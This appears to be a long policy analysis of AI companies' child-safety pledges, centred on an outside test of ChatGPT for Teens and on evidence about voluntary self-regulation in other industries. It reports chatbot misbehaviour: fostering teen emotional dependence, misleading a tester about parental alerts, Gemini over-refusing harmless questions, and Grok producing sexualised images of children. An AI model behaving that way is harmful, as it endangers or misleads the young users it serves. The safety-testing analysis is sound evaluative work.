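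Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in both rounds, and it generally did not give out methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. It also refused to help a 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and repeatedly told her to see a paediatrician. The clinicians thought much of the advice after the launch was sound and in some areas better than before.

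The results were worse for other promises, including OpenAI's promise about emotional dependence. The testers checked it with 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up, and the replies after the launch were mostly the same as before, sometimes almost word for word. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, it answered in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

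### Fewer hotlines, more trusted adults

The table shows how ChatGPT replied to the 201 prompts the psychiatrists flagged. The last column is calculated from the Institute's percentages.

| The reply contained | Before launch | After launch | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 | ±8.7 |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% | −10 | ±9.4 |
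| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 | ±9.6 |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% | −3 | ±8.4 |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 | ±7.3 |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 | ±5.7 |

Chatbots give different answers to the same message, so two rounds of testing would produce somewhat different percentages even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The 95% margin shows how large a difference chance could easily produce. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, it is 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. With 100 prompts in each round, a fall from 33% to 23% would have a margin of 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400, the margin would be 6 points and the fall would be hard to dismiss. With the 201 prompts actually used, the fall in hotlines is larger than its margin, but the true fall could be anything from about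 one point to 19.

The fall in referrals to professionals only just exceeds its margin of error, and the fall in general medical resources doesn't. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, the Institute's own article about the results, Fowler (2026) wrote that the safety net around ChatGPT's advice "got thinner". That is fair for hotlines and urgent language, but it isn't established for the broadest measure, whether a reply offered any resource at all, because a change of three points is well within chance. The claim that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals is better supported because it describes the level after the launch (26%, give or take six points) and not a change, though ChatGPT had been missing almost as many before.

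The formula assumes that the replies are independent, but they are not fully independent. The testers used the same prompts in both rounds, which probably makes the true margin smaller. But many prompts belonged to conversations on a single topic, where one early change in the chatbot's behaviour can affect a dozen later replies, which makes the margin larger. The Institute could resolve this by publishing, for each conversation, how many prompts got a hotline only in the first round and how many only in the second.

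The results by topic suggest that the replies really did change. On depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. A figure of 3% requires at least 29 prompts, and with 30 the margin of error would be about 18 points, much smaller than the 60-point fall. Hotlines also disappeared from replies about mood and mania, and the share naming one halved for psychosis, from 64% to 32%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some kind of resource stayed at 88%. The 77% matters most to a parent whose child is suicidal. For drugs and alcohol, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. The single average of 23% does not show these differences between topics.

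Chatbots can also refer users to crisis hotlines unnecessarily. The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's replies to them included one. A test without such prompts would give a perfect score to a chatbot that added a hotline number to every answer.

OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be true. The number displayed would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school restarted, or if the chatbot offered hotlines to more people who didn't need them. The Institute instead measured the share of serious cases in which the chatbot offered a hotline. OpenAI would need to report that share to answer the criticism, and it has not done so.

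### Whether ChatGPT for Teens caused the change

The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the rounds. If so, the new teenage settings might have played no part in the drop in responses that gave hotline numbers. The missing numbers matter to teenagers who need them whatever the cause, but the cause has to be known to judge whether the launch did harm.

Running the same 201 prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have given the testers a control group. A similar fall there would have pointed to the model, and a fall only on the teenage accounts would have pointed to the new settings. OpenAI also introduced the features gradually, so for a while only some teenage accounts had them. Comparing teenage accounts with and without the features in the same week would have been better still, though outsiders would have needed luck to have both kinds.

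Some of the changes were too large to be due to chance under any assumption. Before the launch, virtually every reply to the flagged prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched prompts, so a 13-year-old may struggle with some of them. Someone evidently decided to shorten the replies, or trained a model that wrote shorter ones, and the safety questions were lost along with the other text.

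### Two alerts, four alerts or none

Press reports of the alerts seem to contradict the Institute. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gave the number in its headline, while Fowler wrote of four. Both are correct, because Tech Times UK counted only the alerts that arrived after the launch. The full report has three separate results:

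| Test | Accounts | Prompts | Prompts flagged by psychiatrists | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health prompts, before launch | One, aged 13 | 990 | 541 | 2 |
| Mental health prompts, after launch | One, aged 13 | 450 | 251 | 2 |
| Experiment on new accounts | More than a dozen | Timed conversations | Not applicable | 0 |

Parental alerts should be measured by episode, meaning a stretch of conversation that warrants alerting a parent, with one alert expected for each. The "two in 450" figure counts prompts instead, so it does not show a failure rate of more than 99%. Of the 450 prompts, 199 did not call for crisis help at all. The other 251 included subjects such as psychosis, for which a reply should mention a crisis resource but OpenAI had not promised to alert parents. A sensible system would also not email a parent about the same child after every prompt. Nobody has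 published how many episodes the 450 prompts contained.

Alerts may have become faster after the launch, though two before and two after are too few to establish this. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other came three days after. Both later alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the subject, which is OpenAI's target. The alert about eating disorders came from a test on 11 September, the day after that feature went live. OpenAI had announced the feature on 18 August, so parents who read the announcement went without this protection for more than three weeks, and OpenAI did not tell them when it began.

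None of the alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent who received one couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. Neither of the later alerts was repeated, even though the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders.

### What no alerts on new accounts can prove

The experiment on new accounts tested how long a conversation had to last before a parent received an alert. The testers played four teenagers: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 17-year-old and a 16-year-old with different eating disorders. Their messages became explicit within the first few exchanges and stayed that way. Each character had conversations lasting less than five minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes and 45 minutes, and two also had hour-long conversations. No alert arrived from any of them.

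If the chance of an alert is p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce no alerts one time in 20 is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). "More than a dozen" accounts means at least 13, and one account for each combination of character and length would make 18. With 13 accounts and no alerts, the true alert rate could be as high as 21%, and with 18 it could be as high as 15%. Either result would rule out a system that catches most explicit disclosures on new accounts.

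OpenAI's objection about the delay after linking therefore matters a great deal, because it reduces the sample size. A company representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI checks a parent's identity before a link takes effect, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to "a bad actor". That is a good reason for a delay. Accounts still waiting for these checks could not have sent an alert whatever the teenager wrote, so they can't be used to judge whether the detector works.

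The Institute's director, Tom Siegel, told NPR that "several" of the accounts had been linked for longer than the initial wait of about three hours. If "several" means five, the upper limit on the alert rate rises to 45%. That result would still be damaging to OpenAI, because a system that sent alerts half the time would send none for all five accounts only about once in 32 tests. If it means three, the chance of no alerts is one in eight, which is too high to support much of a conclusion. The Institute should publish how long each account had been linked.

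Half of the characters had eating disorders, and no alert about eating disorders could have arrived before 10 September. At least one of these conversations probably took place later, because the Institute published a screenshot from 17 September of a free, linked account with the 16-year-old's age. The rest may have too, which the account dates would confirm or rule out.

The delay is itself a problem, because a parent who links accounts on the evening after a frightening conversation would reasonably think the alerts were on. OpenAI could fix this by adding one line on the screen to show when alerts will start.

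ChatGPT also gave teenagers misleading information about the alerts. The account in that screenshot had notifications on, but ChatGPT replied that it wouldn't contact the tester's parents. A teenager who confides in it because of that assurance, and then learns that her father was emailed, has a good reason not to confide again.

### Severity or account history

The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the alerts will miss most first disclosures, including those of a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months only for homework. Missing these disclosures would be a worse fault than a delay of a few hours.

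The evidence for this is thin. The two accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new ones, but they had also been linked for longer and were paid, while the new ones were free. Any of these differences could explain the result. In addition, the first alert after the launch came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round began. Unless the testers had been using that account before the round, it had days of history rather than weeks.

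A better experiment would link all the accounts two weeks in advance. Testers would use half of them for homework and half for conversations about low mood, then make the same explicit disclosure once on every account. Free and paid accounts would be split evenly between the halves. If the detector responds to the severity of the disclosure, both halves would produce alerts at about the same rate. Thirty accounts in each half would be enough to detect a large gap in alert rates, such as 20% against 70%, but not a small one.

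Even then, outsiders would not know why an alert failed to arrive, and the repair depends on the cause. The software may have missed the conversation, one of the reviewers OpenAI uses for self-harm and eating disorders may have decided not to send an alert, or the alert may have been lost on the way.

### A week of pretending to be 13

The age-prediction test used several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from these accounts in more than 160 chats, during school hours and after. They mentioned locker combinations, puberty, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents, and finally wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account into the teenage version.

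The test used a thousand prompts, but the system classifies accounts, so the relevant sample size is only "several". If there were four accounts, the true rate of correct detection within a week could be as high as 53%. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks, and the testers stopped after one. The test is good evidence that a child who is open about being 13 can spend a week in the adult version, but it is not evidence that the system never works. A 15-day test of 30 accounts would have been much harder for OpenAI to dispute.

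OpenAI also told Fried that users get some added content protections while it determines their age, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. The testers noticed no change in the safeguards. Nobody tested the opposite error, in which the software classifies an adult as a child. An assessor needs both error rates, because a company can reduce either one to zero by accepting more of the other.

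### Common Sense Media's interests

Common Sense Media campaigns for laws on children and technology, and alarming test results help its campaigns. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California chatbot bill that the charity had co-sponsored, and that the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025. Three months later, the two organisations dropped their competing ballot initiatives and backed a joint one that would have required independent safety audits of AI companies (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense Media tests AI products, so it had something to gain from that requirement.

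The Youth AI Safety Institute began with an annual budget of $20 million, KRDO reported, and its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation. One funder is therefore connected to OpenAI, whose product failed, and another, Anthropic, competes directly with OpenAI. Tech Policy Press listed these funders alongside Common Sense Media's earlier ratings of Claude as a "moderate risk" and ChatGPT as a "high risk". The difference in ratings may simply reflect the products, and there is no sign that any funder influenced a result. The Institute says it alone controls its research and what it publishes.

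The test's design is better protection than that assurance. The psychiatrists flagged the prompts beforehand, the testers reused them after the launch, and OpenAI saw a draft and could correct facts. The main weakness is that the Institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. This hardly matters for hotlines, since a reply either includes one or doesn't, but it matters for judgements such as whether the chatbot sounded too much like a friend.

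The overall verdict of "unacceptable risk" involves more judgement than the counts do. The Youth AI Safety Institute combines the likelihood of a harm with its estimated consequence, and it expects a chatbot to offer a resource in at least 95% of cases involving the most serious harms. ChatGPT fell below that threshold for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. Someone who considered 85% acceptable could agree with every number in the report and still reject part of the verdict.

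The ratings also do not show a trend. Common Sense Media called ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in August 2025, according to PBS, and a "high risk" that October, according to its own announcement (Common Sense Media, 2025). The Institute has since changed its methods and warns against reading the difference as a change in the product.

### The RAND study and other chatbot tests

In a RAND Corporation study from August 2025, thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly. None of the three gave a direct answer to a question at the highest level of risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those at the lowest. For questions between these levels, the chatbots did not distinguish levels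 of risk as the clinicians had. Gemini often declined to answer even harmless factual questions.

Repeating each question gives a precise result for that question. Getting no direct answers in 100 attempts puts the true rate below 3%. That is reassuring for a user who asks once, but at a 3% rate, someone who asked 30 times would have a 60% chance of getting at least one direct answer. The study's 30 questions also can't represent everything people ask about suicide, and the researchers sent each one without any prior conversation. The Institute asked many questions but repeated them only a few times. A good test needs to repeat a wide range of questions many times and include some asked during longer conversations.

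The companies have since replaced the models RAND tested, so a 2026 scorecard should use the results only as a baseline. They would be useful for that if somebody ran the 30 questions again.

In tests, chatbots have repeatedly done worse in long conversations than on single questions. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), based on a test of several chatbots that November, found that they had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but that they failed in long exchanges even when they answered single questions well. A company that tests its chatbot mainly with single messages will therefore overstate how well its safeguards work for users.

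In 2026 the Institute tested apps sold for mental health. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reported that they were often no safer than general chatbots, and rated one of the most popular, Wysa, an unacceptable risk. Apps that involved licensed human professionals did better. In some of the Institute's tests of apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

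That result shows that a fast alert is possible, but OpenAI might not be able to match it right away. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, while an app with a clinical staff has far fewer, most of whom came for help with their mental health. A false alarm rate that such an app could tolerate would overwhelm OpenAI's reviewers. Still, 15 minutes is a better benchmark than a number chosen by the company being tested.

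### What scripted testers miss

The Institute's testers were adults following a script, and their characters made explicit disclosures within the first few messages. Real teenagers may hint for weeks, joke, or write about a "friend", so the test is easier for a chatbot than real life. A chatbot that fails on an explicit statement will probably do no better with a hint. Failures in a scripted test are therefore stronger evidence than passes.

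In other ways the test accounts were too unlike a real child's. One "13-year-old" sent 990 prompts in a few weeks, covering 13 clinical conditions from ADHD to psychosis. A reviewer at OpenAI might well have concluded that the account belonged to a tester and sent no alert. That would have been a sensible decision, but it would still count as a missed alert. Testers could avoid this by using a separate account for each character and including ordinary chat about school and games around the crisis.

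Scripts also can't reproduce a long relationship with a chatbot. When a teenager has talked to ChatGPT every night for a year, the account holds many memories that can affect the replies. The longest conversations in the alert experiment lasted an hour. Testers could keep a few accounts going for many months at little expense, but they would get only a handful of trials.

ChatGPT also keeps changing, and not always for everyone at once. During a conversation about hearing voices, it interrupted a tester to ask which of two replies she preferred, because she was "giving feedback on a new version". It shouldn't have asked in such a conversation, and the request shows that two accounts may be using different versions on the same day. Any result therefore needs a date, and a test that isn't repeated goes out of date without anyone noticing. Running a fixed set of prompts every week would show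 when a safeguard weakened and by how much.

Scripted tests cannot measure what happens after an alert, such as whether a parent comforts the child or shouts. Testers also have not measured false alarms, which would require many ordinary teenage accounts on which nothing is wrong.

### The records that would settle the dispute

OpenAI has most of the missing evidence. For alerts, it could publish how many conversations on linked accounts its software flagged in a month, the share that reviewers confirmed, the share that led to an alert, and how long the slowest tenth of alerts took. It could also split these figures by whether the account had been flagged before, which would directly test the Institute's theory about account history, and by how long the accounts had been linked, which would show how many families the initial delay affects.

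Those figures would cover only the cases that the software noticed. To find the others, clinicians would have to read a sample of teenagers' unflagged conversations, with names removed. A random sample is inefficient because crises are rare. If the clinicians read 300 conversations and found no missed crisis, the rule of three would put the share of misses below 1%, but in ten million conversations that could still mean almost 100,000 missed crises. It would be better to oversample conversations that scored just under the flagging threshold and then weight the results.

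A useful measure of crisis referrals is the share of serious conversations in which the user saw a hotline, broken down by week and model version. This would show whether referrals fell in August, and whether they fell for adults too. To test age prediction, OpenAI could report how many days each account it later confirmed as a minor's had spent in the adult version.

The outside experts Engadget interviewed for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* disagreed about the product, but all wanted more openness from OpenAI and extensive independent testing before anyone recommended it to families. The Institute has asked for similar data, along with access to new versions before and after their release. OpenAI said the October findings did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice, which it can prove only with figures from actual use.

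## Finding out why some promises are kept and others are not

OpenAI kept its promise of 2 September 2025 to add parental controls, launching them 27 days later. But it had also written that the work was already under way, and the Raine family had just sued it, so it might have launched the same controls that month without the promise. An assessor who finds that a company kept a promise still has to ask whether the promise made any difference. Legislators need to know this when they choose between another pledge and a law, even though it matters little to parents using the controls.

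### What would have happened without the pledge

To credit a pledge with a result, an assessor has to estimate what the company would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe this, so any estimate needs a comparison.

Comparing companies that signed pledges with those that did not may not show whether pledges work, because companies that already take safety seriously are probably more willing to sign and might have behaved better anyway. For example, xAI joined none of the shared pledges covered here, and its chatbot later posted sexualised pictures of children in public, but this might reflect the company's approach to safety rather than the lack of a pledge. Most large American developers also signed something, which leaves few to compare them with.

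Comparing a company with its own past avoids that problem, but other changes in the meantime, such as new models, lawsuits and laws, could explain any difference. Researchers can combine the two comparisons using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose testers got fake election pictures from signatories' tools in 40% of attempts before a pledge and 25% afterwards, while the rate for non-signatories fell from 50% to 40%. The signatories improved by 15 percentage points and the others by 10, so researchers would attribute only 5 points to the pledge. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Nobody appears to have published such figures for the AI pledges on child safety, elections or self-harm.

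An assessor can also check which measures a company had already planned or had to take by law. This check is getting harder to do for chatbots. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. A self-harm safeguard launched since then may exist because a state requires it. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they made any changes they would not have made without the pledge.

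### Chemical companies that joined and those that didn't

The American chemical industry offers a much better comparison than AI does. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had done the most damage to its reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed themselves once a year, no outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

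In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then subtracted the amount expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business.

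The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more than was typical for their sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they cautioned against concluding that membership made firms worse.

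The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but only because firms outside the programme sped up. Members improved at the same rate as before, so the industry-wide trend alone would have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. They also describe a "smoke screen", in which membership makes good and bad companies look alike, so outsiders can't tell which ones to press. The list of 27 logos on the elections accord could have had the same effect.

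### English companies that were doing it anyway

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations in England made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. More than 770 joined. The evaluators had no comparison group and no baseline from before the deal, so they tried to judge each action separately.

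Each organisation was supposed to submit a plan for carrying out its pledge. For *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) read these plans and sorted them by whether the deal had clearly prompted the actions, might have prompted them, or had not prompted them because they were already happening. A plan that began "we have been running an active health programme for a number of years" went into the last group. The researchers took what the organisations wrote at face value, which if anything made the deal look better.

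The results were still poor. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) synthesised the whole evaluation in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* and estimated that the deal had probably brought about 26% of the actions on food, 15% on physical activity, 11% on alcohol and 7% on health at work. One business participant told the researchers that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

Reading companies' plans is a weaker method than measuring emissions, because a company can describe an old project as a new one. But it takes less work, and an assessor could apply it to the AI pledges now. Many entries in the companies' child-safety reports would probably belong in the "already happening" group, including the free detection tools that Google had been offering for years.

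For salt, researchers did have measurements from before the deal. Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, used urine samples to track salt intake in England. Between 2003 and 2010, average daily intake fell each year by 0.20 grams for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. Millett, Laverty and colleagues (2012), in *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England*, had found a similar decline of 0.175 grams a year from 2003 to 2007.

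The earlier salt programme was also voluntary, but in 2011, according to Laverty and colleagues, the food industry got more freedom to set its own targets and monitor itself. They estimate that the slowdown in salt reduction led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018. That estimate depends on the 2011 deal having caused the slowdown, and the study had no comparison country. A critic quoted by the Science Media Centre thought salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. The easiest cuts may also have come first. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trusting the industry more would speed up progress.

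Other partnerships with companies have also had limited success. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries. It found mixed effects on what people bought and on the salt in products, and the partnerships often added little to work already under way.

### Cost and conflict with revenue

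Companies seem to prefer promises that require little of them. Of the 107 organisations that joined the English pledge on exercise in the community, 44 planned to promote local events and none planned to open their facilities at weekends. Knai and colleagues also found that food companies avoided the measures with the best evidence, such as changing prices and restricting marketing.

The White House commitments show the same pattern. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. All 16 had joined an information-sharing forum, but Wang and colleagues credited only seven with belonging to one that shares information about risks, and only two with sharing non-public information with the government. Companies can also rush safety work to meet launch dates. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington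 Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week.

Some evidence suggests that companies don't simply keep the cheapest promises. Helping citizens to understand AI is cheap and good publicity, yet none of the 16 companies earned a point for it, and public awareness was the commitment most often rated "not met" under the elections accord. Character.AI ended open-ended chats with under-18s on schedule, even though they were central to its product. However, it was facing lawsuits over those chats, so continuing them would also have been expensive.

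Cost is the best supported of the proposed causes, because the link between cost and broken promises appears in several industries and across hundreds of organisations. But companies rarely publish what a safeguard costs them, so researchers have to guess which promises were expensive.

### Precise wording

OpenAI and Character.AI met the deadlines they had set themselves, but OpenAI's trusted contacts feature, which had only a loose target date, arrived months late. Vague wording also lets weak measures count as keeping a promise. AI companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who report flaws, and Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that even a scheme excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies".

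A company may make a precise promise because it has nearly finished the work. If OpenAI's engineers had already built most of its parental controls when it promised them within a month, the deadline would have been a good predictor of the launch but not its cause. Naming a task in a pledge also doesn't guarantee that a company will do it. The White House pledge mentioned testing whether models can copy themselves, but Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could come before self-copying.

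The favourable cases come from only two companies. They show that precise promises are easier to judge, but not that precision makes companies keep them.

### Visibility and reporting

A company has more reason to fix a failure that outsiders can see. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified as meeting international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. A certificate was therefore weak evidence of compliance if a firm's customers never checked.

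The Grok case fits this. X's restrictions in January 2026 largely ended the flood of images from Grok's public account, but the separate chatbot, whose pictures only the user sees, still failed Reuters' tests. The difference is striking because the same company controlled both, but this evidence covers only one company in one month.

Companies sometimes break promises even when outsiders can check whether they are kept. The Brennan Center published its findings about all the image generators it had tested in August, and by October only OpenAI's had clearly improved. Anyone with two test accounts could have discovered that adults could message teenagers on Instagram.

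The case for a duty to report rests on even fewer companies. Of the three that reported to Thorn every quarter, Civitai began scanning its models' images after Thorn told it to, but Civitai and Metaphysic both kept postponing other work they had promised. Evidence from other industries adds little support. Responsible Care members had to report to their association every year and improved no faster than non-members. The English government asked for progress reports every spring, but Knai and colleagues found most of them unavailable. Civitai may have acted because an expert read its report and told it what was missing, rather than because it had to report.

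### Size, product and date of signing

The seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0% on Wang and colleagues' scale, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6% (42.9% if calculated from the individual scores in the paper). Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably suited the first group's business better. The first group's two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence.

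The date of signing probably explains none of the difference in how well companies kept their promises. Six of the first seven signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and no later signatory did. The table separates signing date from Forum membership.

| Joined the commitments | Members of the Forum | Other companies |
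|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Six companies, average 74.4% | Inflection, 36.7% |
| September 2023 | None | Eight companies, average 44.6% |
| July 2024 | None | Apple, 13.3% |

Inflection signed on the same day as Google and Microsoft but scored below the average of the companies that signed later. It is the only company that can help separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum. Its score suggests that signing early did not matter much, though this is only one case.

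Forum membership may not be the cause either. The Forum publishes technical advice that could help members keep their commitments, but Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the scoring ended. The members are also among the largest AI developers, with staff to write the documents that earned the points. Size, money, type of product and membership all distinguish the same six companies from the others, and 16 scores are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

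Some evidence also links safety practices to the type of product. JCOTS describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as teenagers in crisis on 10 general assistants and 15 chatbots sold as companions. The general assistants gave specific referrals for help 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the companions. All the general assistants had an explicit policy on self-harm, but fewer than half of the companions did. Companion apps earn money from long emotional conversations, so interrupting them with a helpline number may conflict with their business. But many of these apps also come from small companies, so company size could explain some of the difference.

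### Public scandal

Scandals clearly lead companies to make promises. OpenAI and Meta made their main pledges on self-harm within weeks of a lawsuit and a leaked document, respectively, and X restricted Grok after an international outcry. It is less clear that scandals make companies keep their promises. Meta followed its interim rules of August 2025 with a broader suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters five months later, but it was under scrutiny throughout, so its conduct doesn't show whether companies keep promises once press attention fades.

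Responsible Care gives reason to doubt that public attention makes companies keep their promises. It began after a far worse disaster than anything in this history, yet its members improved no faster than other firms. To learn whether public attention matters, testers would have to repeat the same checks a year or two after a scandal, when few people are watching.

### The threat of law

The most useful evidence on why companies keep voluntary promises comes from a study of air pollution regulation in the United States. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit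 threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement.

So regular inspection seems to help, while a promise made under direct threat may be worth less. Andrew King puts more weight on threats. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the prospect of regulation to discipline their members, and often have third parties check compliance. The two views are compatible if the threat applies to the whole industry and somebody inspects each company. The finding about poor records is more uncomfortable for AI, because the public most wants promises from the companies with the worst histories.

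Among AI developers, the evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety plans as American and European deadlines approached. But Mistral, which is based in the European Union and so is subject to the strictest AI law of the nine, came last. Nine companies are too few to settle the matter, and the grades cover far more than the pledges discussed here.

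### New governments, new owners and abandoned pledges

After taking office in January 2025, the new US administration rescinded its predecessor's executive order on AI. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' 2023 commitments were not undone, so in principle they still stand, but the officials who had obtained them were gone. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center thought the new political climate had also helped companies avoid accountability on elections. His opinion is informed, but nobody has measured the effect.

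The clearest withdrawals concern a different subject, developers' promises to stop work unilaterally if a model came close to certain dangerous abilities. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The same four had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. All four, counting DeepMind as part of Google, signed the Safety by Design principles, so these changes show that well-known signatories will weaken or drop a prominent promise when keeping it might mean falling behind competitors.

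In theory, a shared pledge reduces that competitive pressure because rivals accept the same limits. This works only if companies can see that the others are keeping their word, and the elections accord and the Safety by Design principles give them little way to check. Blocking abuse images is also a much smaller burden on a developer than halting its research, so competition should be a weaker excuse for dropping a child-safety promise.

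Most withdrawals are less public than this. The elections accord expired, OpenAI narrowed its promise about alerts while leaving the old wording online, and Thorn's reports went from quarterly to annual. An assessor should record the date of each change and any reason given, because a company that openly withdraws a pledge at least gives its users the chance to object. There is even less evidence on the effect of new owners. Twitter was consulted on child-safety principles before it changed owners and became X, and Character.AI is looking for a buyer, but two companies are too few to show a pattern.

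### What carries over from chemicals and salt

AI companies probably choose pledges the way other companies do. Large and exposed firms have the most to gain from signing, and any firm would rather promise what it already does. The AI pledges also often let the industry set its own targets.

The same measurements cannot be made for AI developers. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a law required both to report their emissions in the same form. No law requires AI developers to publish how often their models produce a fake ballot or fail to recognize that a teenager is suicidal. There are also too few companies for the same statistical analysis. In 1990, Responsible Care had 130 member firms and well over a thousand non-members, while the Safety by Design principles have eleven signatories.

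Unlike chemical plants, though, software can be tested by outsiders cheaply and as often as they like. Testers could run the same lawful prompts every week on products from signatories and non-signatories, starting before the next pledge is announced. A developer can also change a safeguard in a day, where a factory might need new equipment, so the effect of a pledge could appear or disappear quickly.

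The findings about Responsible Care also describe its early form. The association told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme had by then replaced its codes and added mandatory security rules with third-party verification. King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Measuring a pledge's failure can therefore help improve the pledge.

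### The case for pledges

Pledges can take effect faster than laws. OpenAI and Character.AI each delivered a major change within a month of promising it. Britain proposed its scheme for authorised testers in November 2025, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any. A teenager using a chatbot in the autumn of 2025 would have benefited more from an imperfect alert that year than from a good law in 2027.

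Pledges can also spread good practice, which matters most for small companies that could not develop it alone. Thorn's list of models built to make abuse images lets any hosting site block those models, and a watermark becomes more useful as more platforms can read it. These tools do not strictly need a pledge, but a pledge gives companies a reason to meet and agree on them. Even the English figures are somewhat encouraging, since about a quarter of the food industry's actions might not have happened without the deal.

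The best argument for pledges is that they give outsiders a standard the company has accepted, even if they don't change its behaviour. Senator Warner could demand specific answers from the companies that signed the elections pledge because they had agreed to specific commitments, and researchers could judge OpenAI's alerts against what OpenAI had promised. xAI had made no such promises, so its critics had to argue from general principles or wait for a regulator.

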